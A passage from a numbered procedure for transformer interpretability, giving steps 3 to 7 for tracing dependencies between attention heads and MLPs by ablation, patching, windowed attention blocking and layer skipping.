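3. If I is positive, use the same comparison to find the later heads whose contributions fall. If none do, the dependence probably runs through MLPs or through heads with little direct effect, so repeat the two-by-two test on those components.
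4. If a later head depends on an earlier one but could be either amplifying it or taking directions from it, check whether the earlier head promotes the answer by itself. Then ablate it with the later head's patterns held, and again with the values held.
5. If it's unclear whether one head reads the other directly, patch that single connection and compare the loss with I.
6. If no single head has much effect, slide a window of about four layers through the model. Then block one kind of attention at a time in the window that matters most, and confirm the result on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
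7. If the sweep gives no clear candidates for p and q, skip one layer at a time and measure how much each later layer changes. Start again at step 1 with the pairs that depend on each other most.
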